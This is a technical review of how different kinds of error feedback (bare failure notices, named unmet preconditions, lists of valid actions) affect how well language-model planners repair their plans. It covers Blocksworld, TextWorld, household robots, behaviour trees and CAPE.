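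In Blocksworld, this baseline strengthens the case for the diagnosis. Binary feedback scored 60, eight points below 15 fresh samples. That difference may be chance, but GPT-4 showed no sign of benefiting from seeing its failed plans and being told they were invalid. When the feedback named the first error, GPT-4 beat 15 samples by 19 points and 25 samples by 15 points, so learning the unmet precondition helped it more than ten extra attempts did.

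According to the paper's abstract, re-prompting with a validator keeps "most of the benefits" of more involved methods. This is true even for Blocksworld, where first-error feedback gained 47 points over a single attempt and 15 samples gained 28. But the remaining 19 points are too large a benefit to dismiss, especially for an agent that can't try 15 times.

Different temperature settings complicate the comparison between sampling and binary feedback. The samples used temperature 1, which makes a model's answers vary, while the 2023 loop used temperature 0, which makes them nearly repeatable. A model that always gives its most probable answer may stay close to its first mistake, so some of sampling's lead may come from variety. The comparison between binary and first-error feedback avoids this problem if both loops used the same temperature, which seems likely.

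### Why the names mattered

To a symbolic planner, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld are the same puzzle. In the disguised version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", and taking one block off another becomes "feast". A clear block becomes a "province" object. In one of the sample messages for Mystery Blocksworld, "attack object a" has the unmet precondition "province object a". As in the red block example, the arm can't pick up a block because something is on top of it.

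When that message is in ordinary English, the fix is nearly obvious, because a model trained on human writing has presumably learned that you clear an object by removing whatever is on it. In the disguised version, GPT-4 has to search the rules for an action that makes province(a) true and then check that action's preconditions.

The sample problem shows how long this search can be. Object b is on c, c is on d, and d is on a. GPT-4's plan removes b and then tries to pick up a. Four actions are missing:

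1. feast c from d
2. succumb c
3. feast d from a
4. succumb d

Anyone who pictures a stack of blocks sees that c and d have to come off first. Without the picture, one has to work backwards from province(a), which requires "feast d from a", which requires province(d), which requires "feast c from d". The error message supplies only the unmet precondition, province(a).

GPT-4 also started lower, with 4 correct plans out of 100 instead of 40. A bad plan can contain several faults, and a loop that reveals one fault per round may run out of rounds before GPT-4 fixes them all. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, attribute the low Mystery scores to the difficulty of producing plausible plans. Both explanations may be right. One could test the first by adding to each message the actions that make the missing predicate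 true. If scores rose, GPT-4's trouble would lie in working out which actions satisfy the unmet condition.

In graph colouring, GPT-4 did act on the feedback. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati found that when a message pointed out two connected points with the same colour, GPT-4's next answer gave them different colours 94% of the time (1,004 of 1,066 messages). Yet GPT-4 solved no more problems than with binary feedback. Recolouring a point to fix one clash can create another, so the message identifies a fault but gives little help with the colouring as a whole. Similarly, in the Game of 24, knowing that an expression makes 18 doesn't show which operation to change.

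Only the two versions of Blocksworld test feedback that names an unmet precondition. The group's general conclusion is therefore based largely on other kinds of error message and on a puzzle whose vocabulary GPT-4 could not use.

Stechly and colleagues also tried false feedback, telling GPT-4 that two correctly coloured points clashed. They report that it again complied 94% of the time, and conclude that it applies corrections blindly. The figure may be too high, because the test seems to check whether the two points have different colours afterwards, and they already did before the message. Still, if a model follows wrong diagnoses almost as readily as right ones, it is very important that the program or model writing them is reliable.

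### GPT-4 as the judge of its own plans

The same experiments also tested GPT-4 as the validator, and it performed badly. This finding is separate from the one about the content of feedback, because a model may be unable to diagnose its own plan and still make good use of a correct diagnosis.

When GPT-4 judged its own answers, it solved 55 Blocksworld problems, compared with 87 when VAL named the first error. In the other three domains, it solved fewer problems when it judged its own answers than it did in a single attempt: 3 in the Game of 24, 2 in graph colouring and none in Mystery Blocksworld.

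In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans that the loop produced, or 84%. This rate exaggerates how often it approves bad plans, because the loop ends as soon as GPT-4 approves any plan, so the invalid plans left at the end are mostly ones it wrongly approved. On 500 Blocksworld plans that the researchers prepared separately in 2024, it approved 64 of 345 invalid ones, or 19%. GPT-4 had written 45 of those invalid plans itself, and it approved 17 of them.

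In other domains, GPT-4 was far too strict. It rejected 100 of 103 valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld. In the 2023 graph-colouring test, it produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 problems but never recognised one as correct.

GPT-4 was better at judging whether a plan was valid than at explaining why it wasn't. Of 40 non-executable plans it had written, it recognised 25 as invalid, but it never correctly named the first failing action and the unmet precondition. The self-critique loop therefore gave GPT-4 mostly false diagnoses, so its results can't be used to measure how much correct ones would help.

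Later models did much better with a more careful procedure. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told the model to check the plan as VAL does, testing each action's preconditions in turn and writing down the resulting state. They used models from 2024 and put 16 solved examples in the planning prompt. The table gives the percentage of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved. The third column gives the results when they judged each plan by a vote across five separate critiques.

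| Domain | No critique | Self-critique with voting | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

The step-by-step check accounts for most of the gain. On a harder set of Blocksworld problems, self-critique without voting reached 79.5%. The score fell to 74.4% when Bohnet and colleagues removed the action definitions from the critique prompt, and to 64.0% when they also removed the instructions for checking an action. With only a general request to evaluate the plan, it was 57.5%, barely above the score with no critique.

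GPT-4's results probably depend on more than the prompt. When the Arizona State group also asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging, its share of correct verdicts in Blocksworld rose from 72% to 78%, but the loop solved 53 problems instead of 55. Results also vary by model. With the procedure from Bohnet and colleagues, GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2% on the smaller Blocksworld problems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5%.

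These results contradict the general claim that language models can't usefully judge their own plans. They don't show how much the explanation helps beyond the verdict, because Bohnet and colleagues didn't compare full critiques with a bare "wrong" or with repeated sampling.

### A design built on the validator

The Arizona State group turned its findings into a general design, LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and outside critics check it. Some critics test hard constraints, as VAL does for preconditions and goals. Others, which may themselves be language models, assess qualities such as style or fit with the user's preferences. A controller combines the criticisms into the next prompt. The system returns a plan once all the critics that test hard constraints accept it.

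The design guarantees that any plan it returns satisfies the hard critics, but whether it finds one depends on what the language model can produce. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 reached 82% in Blocksworld, 70% in Logistics (a domain about moving packages by truck and plane) and about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld.

Kambhampati and colleagues let the critics give anything from "try again" to a list of every error. A constructive critic can also suggest a different plan or part of one. Somewhat surprisingly, the group kept these richer messages after concluding that the feedback's content hardly mattered. The Blocksworld row gives a reason to keep them. But the paper doesn't test whether a constructive critic does better than one that only rejects plans, so the case for suggesting remedies needs other evidence.

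### Reasoning models

Unlike GPT-4, newer reasoning models solve the original Blocksworld test almost perfectly. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved 99.1% of the problems in one attempt, which leaves little room for better error messages to improve the result.

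A validator still helps these models on harder problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which needed plans of at least 20 steps. The model solved 23.6% in one attempt and 98.2% after up to seven rounds with a validator. Its score also rose from 64% to 94% on 50 hard graph-colouring problems, and from 12.7% to 43.6% on 55 puzzles from the box-pushing game Sokoban.

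The researchers didn't vary the feedback or compare it with fresh attempts, and they acknowledge that they can't know how o1 uses a critique. But a rough calculation separates the three results. Suppose the feedback was useless and each round was simply a new attempt with the same chance of success. Eight attempts at 23.6% would solve

1 − (1 − 0.236)⁸ ≈ 88%

of the Blocksworld problems. Eight is a generous count, since it adds a first attempt to the seven rounds. The 88% is also an upper limit, because extra attempts help less when some problems are much harder than others. Here they were, as o1-preview's successes came mostly from plans of fewer than 28 steps. Its actual score of 98.2% is well above that limit, so it probably gained something from the messages or from the record of its failed plans. In graph colouring and Sokoban, extra attempts alone could account for the improvement.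 As with GPT-4, ordinary Blocksworld is where feedback seems to have added something that more attempts could not.

In Mystery Blocksworld, Zhang and colleagues raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 43.3% to 65.5% with up to five rounds of feedback. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 started at zero and gained only about four points each. This may be because a model has to be able to reason with the unfamiliar rules before it can use feedback about them. But extra attempts also help a model that succeeds 43% of the time much more than one that never succeeds, so either explanation could account for the result.

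Their messages also contained more than unmet preconditions. A second program estimated the plan's likely goal and reported any mismatch with the real one. The main gains also include the effect of a better prompt. GPT-4o's score in ordinary Blocksworld rose by 34 points in the main comparison, but when Zhang and colleagues added the prompt and the feedback separately, the feedback accounted for 14.5 points.

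No published experiment with a reasoning model seems to have repeated the comparison between a bare "invalid" and the unmet precondition. Such a test would need problems the model often fails on the first attempt, such as long Blocksworld plans or Mystery Blocksworld, and a group that gets the same number of fresh attempts. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, vary the content of the message, but with two smaller, non-reasoning models. They also divide the diagnosis into parts, which the GPT-4 experiments never did.

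## Which part of an error message helps: the VeriHarness experiment

A detailed error message can contain the place where a plan failed, the command that failed, and the commands that would have worked. Ray and Goyal gave models different combinations of these and counted how many text games the models won. Nearly all the benefit came from the list of commands that would have worked.

### One failed command, four messages

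Ray and Goyal's test program, VeriHarness, runs the same kind of plan-and-check loop as the GPT-4 and VAL experiment. They generated 50 games with TextWorld, which produces small text adventures. Each game has three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. A plan has at most four commands and always starts from the beginning of the game. Ray and Goyal tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small by current standards. Each model gets four calls per game, so it can make up to three repairs.

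In one game, the model proposed the commands "go east", "open chest", and "take spork". The second command failed because the chest was already open. The four kinds of feedback describe this failure as follows.

| Feedback | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Raw message | "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." |
| Location and observed value | A failure label, the position of the command and its text, "open chest" |
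| All information in prose | The position, the text "open chest" and 12 admissible commands, in sentences |
| All information in named fields | The same, as a JSON record with a failure label |

"Command 1" is the second command because the program counts from zero. A model that counts from one would look for the fault in "go east". Adding the text of the command removes this ambiguity but otherwise adds almost no information, because the raw message already gives the position and every retry prompt includes the rejected plan.

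With the named fields, the model replaced its plan with "go east", "examine type 4 chest", "take spork from type 4 chest", and won. The last command came directly from the list. The list also gives the object's name in the game, "type 4 chest", and includes "close type 4 chest", which implies that the chest is open. No message states the unmet precondition (that the chest must be closed before it can be opened), but a careful reader could infer it from the list.

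### Games won

The table gives the number of games solved out of 50, with the number solved on the first attempt, before any feedback, in brackets.

| Feedback | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw message | 14 (8) | 8 (6) |
| Location and observed value | 18 (11) | 9 (8) |
| All information in prose | 35 (9) | 29 (6) |
| All information in named fields | 36 (9) | 29 (7) |

The full record in named fields raised success by 44 percentage points for Qwen (95% interval 28 to 60) and 42 for Llama (28 to 56) compared with the raw message. Most of the gain came from the list, which raised success by 36 points for Qwen (20 to 52) and 40 for Llama (26 to 54) when added to the location and observed value.

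Runs with the location and observed value won slightly more games than runs with the raw message, but the feedback probably didn't cause the difference. Three of Qwen's four extra wins came on the first attempt, before it had received any feedback. After a failed first attempt, Qwen repaired 7 of 39 games with the location and observed value and 6 of 42 with the raw message. Llama repaired 1 of 42 and 2 of 44, respectively. With the full information in prose, Qwen repaired 26 of 41 and Llama repaired 23 of 44.

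With the raw message, almost every lost game ended on an impossible command (35 of 36 for Qwen and 41 of 42 for Llama). When the message listed the admissible commands in prose, only 2 of Qwen's 15 losses and 4 of Llama's 21 ended that way. Most of the other losses were presumably plans that ran to the end without winning. VAL would classify such plans as executable but not valid, and a list of admissible commands can't fix them.

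The format made no clear difference to success. Named fields did 2 points better than prose for Qwen (−8 to 12) and equally well for Llama (−12 to 12). They saved 17 calls over the 50 games for Qwen and 12 for Llama, though the record also had a failure label that the prose lacked. The position of a message in the conversation may matter more than its format. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that the same error text can lead to different next actions depending on where it appears.

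### More calls, and an error the validator missed

On 15 of the games, Ray and Goyal varied the number of calls.

| Calls allowed | Qwen, raw message | Qwen, named fields | Llama, raw message | Llama, named fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 11 |

Doubling the calls from four to eight won no extra games with the raw message. Repetition probably doesn't explain this, even though the models always chose the most probable output. When Qwen played 20 games three times each with some randomness (temperature 0.3), it still won only 17 of 60 with the raw message, compared with 41 with prose and 44 with named fields.

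The experiment has no control group in which the model starts over each time without seeing its failed plans. In a graph-colouring test of GPT-4, such a control did as well as detailed feedback, so it would have been useful here.

Ray and Goyal also ran a small coding experiment with 15 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They gave the validator one visible test per problem and kept the full test suite for scoring. Qwen's first answers passed all 15 visible tests, but one answer failed the full suite. Since the validator had accepted that answer, it sent no feedback, and Qwen finished with 14 of 15 under every policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show which message is best for repairing code, but it does show that error messages can't help with a fault that the validator doesn't check for.

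### How much the list gives away

In a two-step quest, a list of admissible commands comes close to giving the answer. Once the agent has gone east in the spork game, one of the 12 listed commands wins. Each of the three remaining plans has room for three commands after "go east", so a program choosing from the list at random could try nine of the 12 and have up to a 75% chance of winning. The true figure would be lower, because some commands change the state and make others impossible. Still, the two models repaired between half and two-thirds of their failed games with the list, so they may have done little more than try the listed commands one after another. A control group that chose commands from the list at random would show how much the models contributed.

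In a longer quest, the list would probably help less, because the right next command may look no more promising than the others. The list is also longer in a richer world, and VeriHarness cuts it off after 12 commands without ranking them.

A list of legal moves can help even when nothing has failed. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, a 2025 paper on training models to make decisions, removing the legal moves from the tic-tac-toe prompt cut the average return from 0.75 to 0.45. So part of the gain in TextWorld may not come from diagnosing errors. Models also don't always follow such a list. The ALFWorld agents in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) received the admissible actions at every turn but chose an action outside the list 11.8% of the time.

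Ray and Goyal correctly conclude that the alternatives account for most of the improvement among the messages they compared. But they did not test a message such as "the chest is already open". Their result is therefore compatible with the Blocksworld result, in which naming the unmet precondition helped GPT-4 without any list of moves. Adding one group that receives only the unmet precondition and another that receives only the list would allow a direct comparison.

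### Diagnosis without a list of moves

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) comes closest to testing that missing condition, using a planning system for trucks, drones and robot arms. A language model writes a plan, and a program then tries to compute movements that satisfy the timing and safety rules. If it can't, it reports what went wrong and which tasks were involved. One kind of report names a guard that is false. A guard is a condition that a machine must meet before it can switch to a new behaviour, so a false guard is very close to an unmet precondition.

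In the paper's worked example, two trucks take direct routes and reach the same point at the same time. The report identifies the violated separation rule and the two movement tasks. The model then sends one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, which at one metre per second misses a 20-second deadline. After a second report describes the fault, the model works out for itself two 20-metre routes that use the shared road at different times.

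The researchers compared these reports with a bare notice that an error had occurred, and kept the rest of the system the same. The table shows the percentage of runs that completed the mission.

| Model | "An error occurred" | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 58.6 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0 | 76.4 |

These models are much stronger than those in VeriHarness, and they gained 11 to 24 points without a list of alternatives. The gain varied a lot between scenes. With Qwen3.7-Plus, success in a scene with trucks and a robot arm rose from 0% to 95%, while in two household scenes it either was already near 100% with the bare notice or fell slightly with the full report. Each figure in the table comes from 28 missions run five times, so DeepSeek's smaller gain may be partly chance. The reports also covered syntax errors and broken timing rules, and the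 paper doesn't give separate results for false guards.

Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain for room layouts in *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*. They had GPT-5.4 write many small checking programs for each room description and combined the programs' votes into one verdict. With binary feedback, the layout generator received its last layout and the verdict "False". With detailed feedback, it also received the reasons from the programs that had rejected the layout, starting with the most reliable program. A reason might be that the music stands face away from the chairs.

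The generator made 25 layouts for each of five rooms, with up to ten rounds per layout. A human evaluator approved 23.4% of layouts made without a verifier, 65.6% with binary feedback and 89.6% with detailed feedback. Layouts took an average of 6.37 rounds with binary feedback and 2.21 with detailed feedback. Diagnosis and remedy are hard to separate in this task, since anyone told that the stands face the wrong way knows to turn them round.

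Binary feedback did better in one of the five rooms, where the evaluator approved all 25 of its layouts, compared with 84% for detailed feedback. The binary runs for that room averaged 10.0 rounds, so all of them reached the limit. The verifier was probably rejecting layouts that the evaluator would have approved. If so, its detailed reasons would have led the generator to change things that were already right, while "False" alone didn't indicate what to change.

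A detailed message also adds less when the raw error is already informative. Woo and colleagues cite a study of agents that write database queries, in which raw database errors worked about as well as feedback based on the database's structure. A database error often names the faulty part of the query, so it is closer to a diagnosis than TextWorld's "not admissible".

### Diagnosis and remedy together

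Many systems send a diagnosis and a remedy in the same message. For example, *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) compares a security scanner's finding alone with an explanation of the danger and the changes needed. The explained version tended to produce better repairs, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the instructions.

*GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the parts. It checks plans for assistants that combine software tools, such as one that adds reverb to a recording, mixes it with music and draws the waveform. It treats each plan as a graph, with steps as nodes and the connections between them as edges. The researchers took correct plans, swapped tools or removed steps, and trained a neural network to detect these errors. The network scores the whole plan and estimates the risk that each step uses the wrong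 tool and that each connection is missing a step.

If the score is too low, a language model receives the riskiest places in the plan, with up to three candidate tools for each. It can make at most three edits, all chosen from the candidates, and the system keeps the new plan only if its score is higher. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's plans, each written in one go, that exactly matched the reference plan on four sets of requests.

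| Feedback | HuggingFace | Multimedia | DailyLife | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original plan) | 34.2 | 49.6 | 72.8 | 36.8 |
| Full | 43.8 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 42.8 |
| Without the plan's score | 35.6 | 49.0 | 78.6 | 40.8 |
| Without the risks of steps | 34.8 | 50.0 | 78.6 | 42.8 |
| Without the risks of connections | 34.8 | 52.2 | 73.8 | 36.8 |

On HuggingFace and Multimedia, removing any one part of the feedback lost most of the gain. On DailyLife and UltraTool, the risks of connections accounted for most of the gain. This makes sense for DailyLife, where GPT-4o already chose nearly all the right tools, so advice about replacing them could help little.

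Hao and colleagues removed each kind of feedback together with its part of the prompt, which probably included the candidate tools. If so, their results show which faults were useful to report, but not whether the model needed the fault's location, the candidate tools or both. The researchers also allowed only one revision and never ran the plans.

### When more detail made answers worse

*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) added the diagnosis and the remedy to the feedback one at a time. GPT-4o answered questions in mathematics, logic and common-sense reasoning, and a second copy of GPT-4o checked the answers with tools such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. When the checker judged an answer wrong, it returned "Incorrect" alone, "Incorrect" with a reason, or "Incorrect" with a reason and a method for fixing the answer.

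In one example, GPT-4o had to find the smallest n for which exactly half of the fractions 1/1 to 1/n have terminating decimals. It answered 10. The reason given for the error is that it treated 6 as half of 10. The method given is to keep counting until the number of such fractions equals n/2, and it includes the answer, 12, as in the spork example.

GPT-4o either used the feedback to write a new answer or edited its old one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over each whole question set.

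| Feedback | Mathematics, new | Mathematics, edited | Logic, new | Logic, edited | Common sense, new | Common sense, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 69.7 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 77.3 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| With the reason | 74.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 84.3 |
| With the reason and the method | 73.4 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 83.8 |

The clearest benefit was in mathematics, where giving the reason before a new attempt raised the score by 5.2 points, or about 18 questions. Adding the method to the reason then lowered the score slightly. When GPT-4o edited old answers in logic, full feedback scored 3 points (nine questions) lower than "Incorrect" alone. In common sense, the equivalent drop was only two questions, which could easily be chance.

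The verifier's mistakes may explain why detail helped less outside mathematics. A model that edits its answer to fit a mistaken reason can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In mathematics, the verifier's verdicts were right 85% of the time, and GPT-4o's original answers were right 69.4% of the time. In logic, the figures were 77% and 75.3%, so approving every answer would have been almost as accurate as using the verifier. In common sense, it would have been just as accurate. The verifier's mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because its reasons seemed to help a little in logic and common sense when GPT-4o started again from scratch.

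## Robot plans that name the failed condition: behaviour trees and CAPE

The models in the GPT-4 and VeriHarness experiments could start every new attempt from the beginning. A robot usually has to carry on from wherever it stopped, perhaps with a mug in its hand and the fridge door half open. It also has to find out the state of the room for itself, whereas a game engine already has the full list of facts.

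Roboticists could repair a plan at the failed condition before they used language models for planning. Their method uses behaviour trees, which game developers invented to control computer opponents and which many robots now run.

### A plan with three replies

A behaviour tree is a plan that a program runs from the top again and again, for example ten times a second. Each pass sends a signal, called a tick, down the tree. A node that receives a tick returns success, failure or running, and nothing else. Four kinds of node are enough for most plans:

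- A condition node checks a predicate and returns success or failure.
- An action node carries out an action and returns running until it finishes.
- A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. It succeeds only if they all succeed.
- A fallback node also ticks its children from left to right, but stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running. It fails only if they all fail.

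When the plan fails, the top node returns only "failure", but the program can still search the tree for the condition node that returned failure on the last tick. The diagnosis comes from the structure of the plan, so the nodes don't need to include error messages.

### Replacing the condition that failed

Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren (2016), in *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees*, built a planner around this search. It needs a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, like the table for the apple task, and it works as follows:

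1. Start with a tree that contains only the goal conditions.
2. Run the tree until it returns failure.
3. Find a condition that failed and that the planner has not expanded before.
4. Look up every action that makes this condition true.
5. Replace the condition with a subtree that first checks it and, if it is false, checks the preconditions of such an action and then carries out the action.
6. Go back to step 2.

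Take the apple task again, from the same starting state but with holding(apple) as the whole goal. The first tree is a single condition, which fails. Only one action makes it true, so the planner replaces it with this subtree:

```
Fallback
  holding(apple)?
  Sequence
    at(fridge)?
    in(apple, fridge)?
    is_open(fridge)?
    hand_empty?
    take(apple, fridge)
```

The new tree fails too, because the robot is not at the fridge. The planner needs three expansions in all.

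| Failed condition | Action in the new subtree | What happens on the next run |
|---|---|---|
| holding(apple) | take(apple, fridge) | The tree fails at at(fridge). |
| at(fridge) | go_to(fridge) | The robot walks to the fridge, then the tree fails at is_open(fridge). |
| is_open(fridge) | open(fridge) | The robot opens the door and takes the apple. |

The planner works backwards from the goal and adds only the steps that the current state requires. If the fridge door had been open, is_open(fridge) would have succeeded and the planner would not have added a branch for opening it. In NSI's grafting, a language model writes the new branch instead.

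Because the program rechecks the conditions on every tick, the finished tree also handles interference. If someone shuts the fridge before the robot has taken the apple, is_open(fridge) fails again and the robot reopens the door without replanning. If someone hands the robot the apple, holding(apple) succeeds and the robot skips the remaining steps.

New branches can conflict with old ones. In an example from Colledanchise and colleagues, a robot is carrying a cube to its goal when a ball blocks the only path. The robot needs an empty hand to move the ball, but the existing tree first makes sure the robot is holding the cube. The planner detects the conflict and moves the new branch further left so it runs earlier. The robot then puts the cube down, moves the ball and picks the cube up again.

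The method assumes that some order of the branches avoids every conflict and that the list of preconditions is complete. If the fridge door is stuck, open(fridge) fails even though all its listed preconditions hold. The planner has already expanded is_open(fridge), so unless the list has another way to open a fridge, the search in step 3 finds nothing to expand, and the algorithm has no step for that case. Colledanchise and colleagues illustrate the planner with two simulated robots, one that clears obstacles and one that assembles a mobile phone, but report no success rates.

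### Error codes in Nav2

Nav2, an open-source robot navigation system, adds an error code to the failure status when something goes wrong inside an action. Its behaviour trees call separate programs (servers) to plan a route, smooth it and steer along it. When a server fails, it writes a number identifying the type of failure to memory shared by the whole tree.

A condition node can then read the error code. The node in ROS's *Class AreErrorCodesPresent* checks whether the code is in a given set, and Nav2 builds more specific nodes from this node, such as WouldAPlannerRecoveryHelp. If the code is in the set, the tree goes on to a recovery. Otherwise it skips the recovery, since repeating the attempt would probably fail in the same way.

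In the Nav2 source code, route planning triggers a recovery when it returns the code for an unknown error, no valid route or a timeout. Path smoothing does the same for an unknown error, a timeout or a failure to smooth the path. Attempting a recovery when the cause is unknown seems sensible for a robot that can easily back up or wait, but it means that an "unknown" code does no more than a bare failure would.

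These codes are less specific than an unmet precondition. A "no valid route" code helps the robot choose whether to try a general recovery, but it doesn't identify the closed door blocking the route, so the robot can't work out that it should open that door. The developers later added text messages alongside the numbers. According to their announcement, *[Nav2] Support for Error Codes and (New) Error Messages!*, these give operators and automated systems more detail about a failure.

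Passing the reason up to the program that gave the robot its task is also hard. In a developers' discussion, *Error codes in NavigateToPose/NavigateThroughPoses*, one participant points out that users can run any tree they like, so no general rule can identify why a tree failed. A code such as 503 would help only if the program receiving it could identify which server uses the 500s and what that server's third error means. A language model assigning the task would have the same problem unless something translated the code into words.

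### CAPE: from an unmet precondition to a corrective step

In *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a language model chooses the remedy, which a behaviour-tree planner would instead look up. The model writes a plan in English, one step at a time. A smaller language model matches each step to the most similar skill on the robot's list, and a program checks the skill's preconditions against the current state.

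If a precondition is false, the program adds an error to the unfinished plan and prompts the model for a better step. In one example, the task is to organise a pantry, and the model proposes putting the cereal on the shelf. The program adds "Error: I am not holding cereal. A correct step would be to:" and the model continues with "Grab cereal". This step replaces the failed one, and planning continues.

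A corrective action can also fail and need its own correction. While preparing for a run, a one-armed robot can't pick up an energy drink because it is already holding a cap. The language model proposes putting the cap on the door, which fails because the robot isn't near the door, so the model proposes walking to the door. This is the same backward reasoning as in the expanded tree, but the model has no list of actions or effects, so it has to guess from general knowledge which step would make the missing condition true.

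Raman and colleagues compared three levels of detail in the error:

| Variant | Message after a failure |
|---|---|
| Success only | "Task Failed" |
| Implicit cause | "I cannot", then the action and the object |
| Explicit cause | The same, then "because" and the unmet precondition |

The prompt always includes the task and the steps so far, so the implicit cause probably adds little information. Some runs with the explicit cause also gave the model three examples of errors with their corrections.

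Other runs changed how the system matches a written step to a skill. The usual score is C + βP, where C measures how similar the step and the skill are in meaning, P is the average log probability of the words in the step, and β is a fixed weight. Either term can swamp the other. Raman and colleagues' alternative multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1:

score = ((C + 1) / 2) · e^P

A skill now scores well only if the model considered the step likely and the skill is close to it in meaning.

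### Results in simulation and on the robot

The simulated tests used VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with 100 tasks in each of seven homes. The physical tests used Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, which had 14 skills and attempted six tasks in each of two rooms. The language models came from OpenAI's davinci-instruct line, part of the GPT-3 generation.

The researchers used three baselines. The first plans without feedback. The second, re-sampling, goes down the model's list of candidate steps until it finds one that can run, and stops if none can. The third, SayCan, scores the available skills by the probability the language model assigns them and whether they can run now, then picks the highest-scoring one. The version of SayCan reported below always had correct information about which skills could run.

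A plan counts as executable if every step can run. Five people judged whether each plan in a sample achieved its task, considering only the steps before the first impossible one. The table gives percentages of plans.

| Method | Correct, simulation | Executable, simulation | Correct, Spot | Executable, Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.2 | 72.5 | 16.7 | 41.6 |
| Re-sampling | 38.9 | 76.4 | 13.3 | 75.0 |
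| SayCan | 28.9 | 100.0 | 28.3 | 83.3 |
| Success only | 41.1 | 97.6 | 18.3 | 75.0 |
| Implicit cause | 42.2 | 97.9 | 20.0 | 75.0 |
| Explicit cause | 42.6 | 98.3 | 31.7 | 100.0 |
| Explicit cause, new score | 48.5 | 98.6 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| Explicit cause, examples | 47.0 | 98.6 | 45.0 | 100.0 |
| Explicit cause, examples, new score | 49.6 | 96.3 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

Naming the failed precondition contributed little to the improvement that Raman and colleagues emphasise, a rise in correct plans from 28.9% with SayCan to 49.6% with their best variant. In simulation, 41.1% of plans were correct when the feedback was only "Task Failed", and the full explanation added 1.5 points. The percentages are consistent with 270 judgments per method, in which case the full explanation would have added four favourable judgments. The new matching score and the worked examples each helped more than the full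 explanation did.

On Spot, the explanation raised correctness from 18.3% to 31.7% and the number of executable plans from nine to all 12. These results are only weak evidence that the explanation helps, because there were just 12 plans per method and the judges agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance on the explicit-cause plans.

The number of errors each variant fixed is better evidence that the explanation helped. Raman and colleagues count an error as resolved if the plan moves on to the next step before another error occurs. One can calculate the share each method resolved from their simulation totals.

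| Method | Resolved | Unresolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-sampling | 202 | 5,168 | 4% |
| Success only | 191 | 553 | 26% |
| Implicit cause | 217 | 436 | 33% |
| Explicit cause | 214 | 292 | 42% |
| Explicit cause, examples | 396 | 225 | 64% |

Each extra piece of information made the next step more likely to work. The methods ran into different errors, so the shares aren't perfectly comparable, but the trend is clear. The extra information had little effect on the final result because the model could try again. The model needed 1.08 corrections per plan when the feedback was "Task Failed" and 0.72 when it named the unmet precondition. The diagnosis mainly saved retries, as in the fridge example with unlimited attempts.

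An agent can avoid impossible actions and still plan badly. In simulation, SayCan never chose an impossible action, yet people judged fewer of its plans correct than those of any other method in the table. Raman and colleagues explain that the language model often gave a low probability to the action needed to satisfy a precondition, so SayCan picked a possible but useless action instead. An agent that tries the obvious action and learns why it failed can use that information to choose the less obvious step it needs first.

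### Other tests in simulated homes

Several later studies gave household agents a reason for each failure, with mixed results. In *LoTa-Bench* (2024), the agent might be told that an object isn't visible because it is inside a named container. With the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, completed tasks rose from 45 to 50 out of 208. With the 13-billion-parameter model, they fell from 44 to 37. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. One might have expected a larger gain, since the baseline agent wasn't told that a step had failed, let alone why.

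GPT-4o gained more in *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for household planning. It could replan up to three times after receiving an error that named the type of mistake, such as a missing step, and its success rate rose by more than 10%. It also added more unnecessary steps. The gain includes the effect of the extra attempts, so it is an upper limit on the error message's contribution.

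The benchmark's sample prompt for writing action sequences also contains much of the information a diagnosis would supply. It lists the initial state and explains in plain words what each action needs, such as an empty hand for grasping. If the replanning runs used a similar prompt, a bare failure notice might have been enough.

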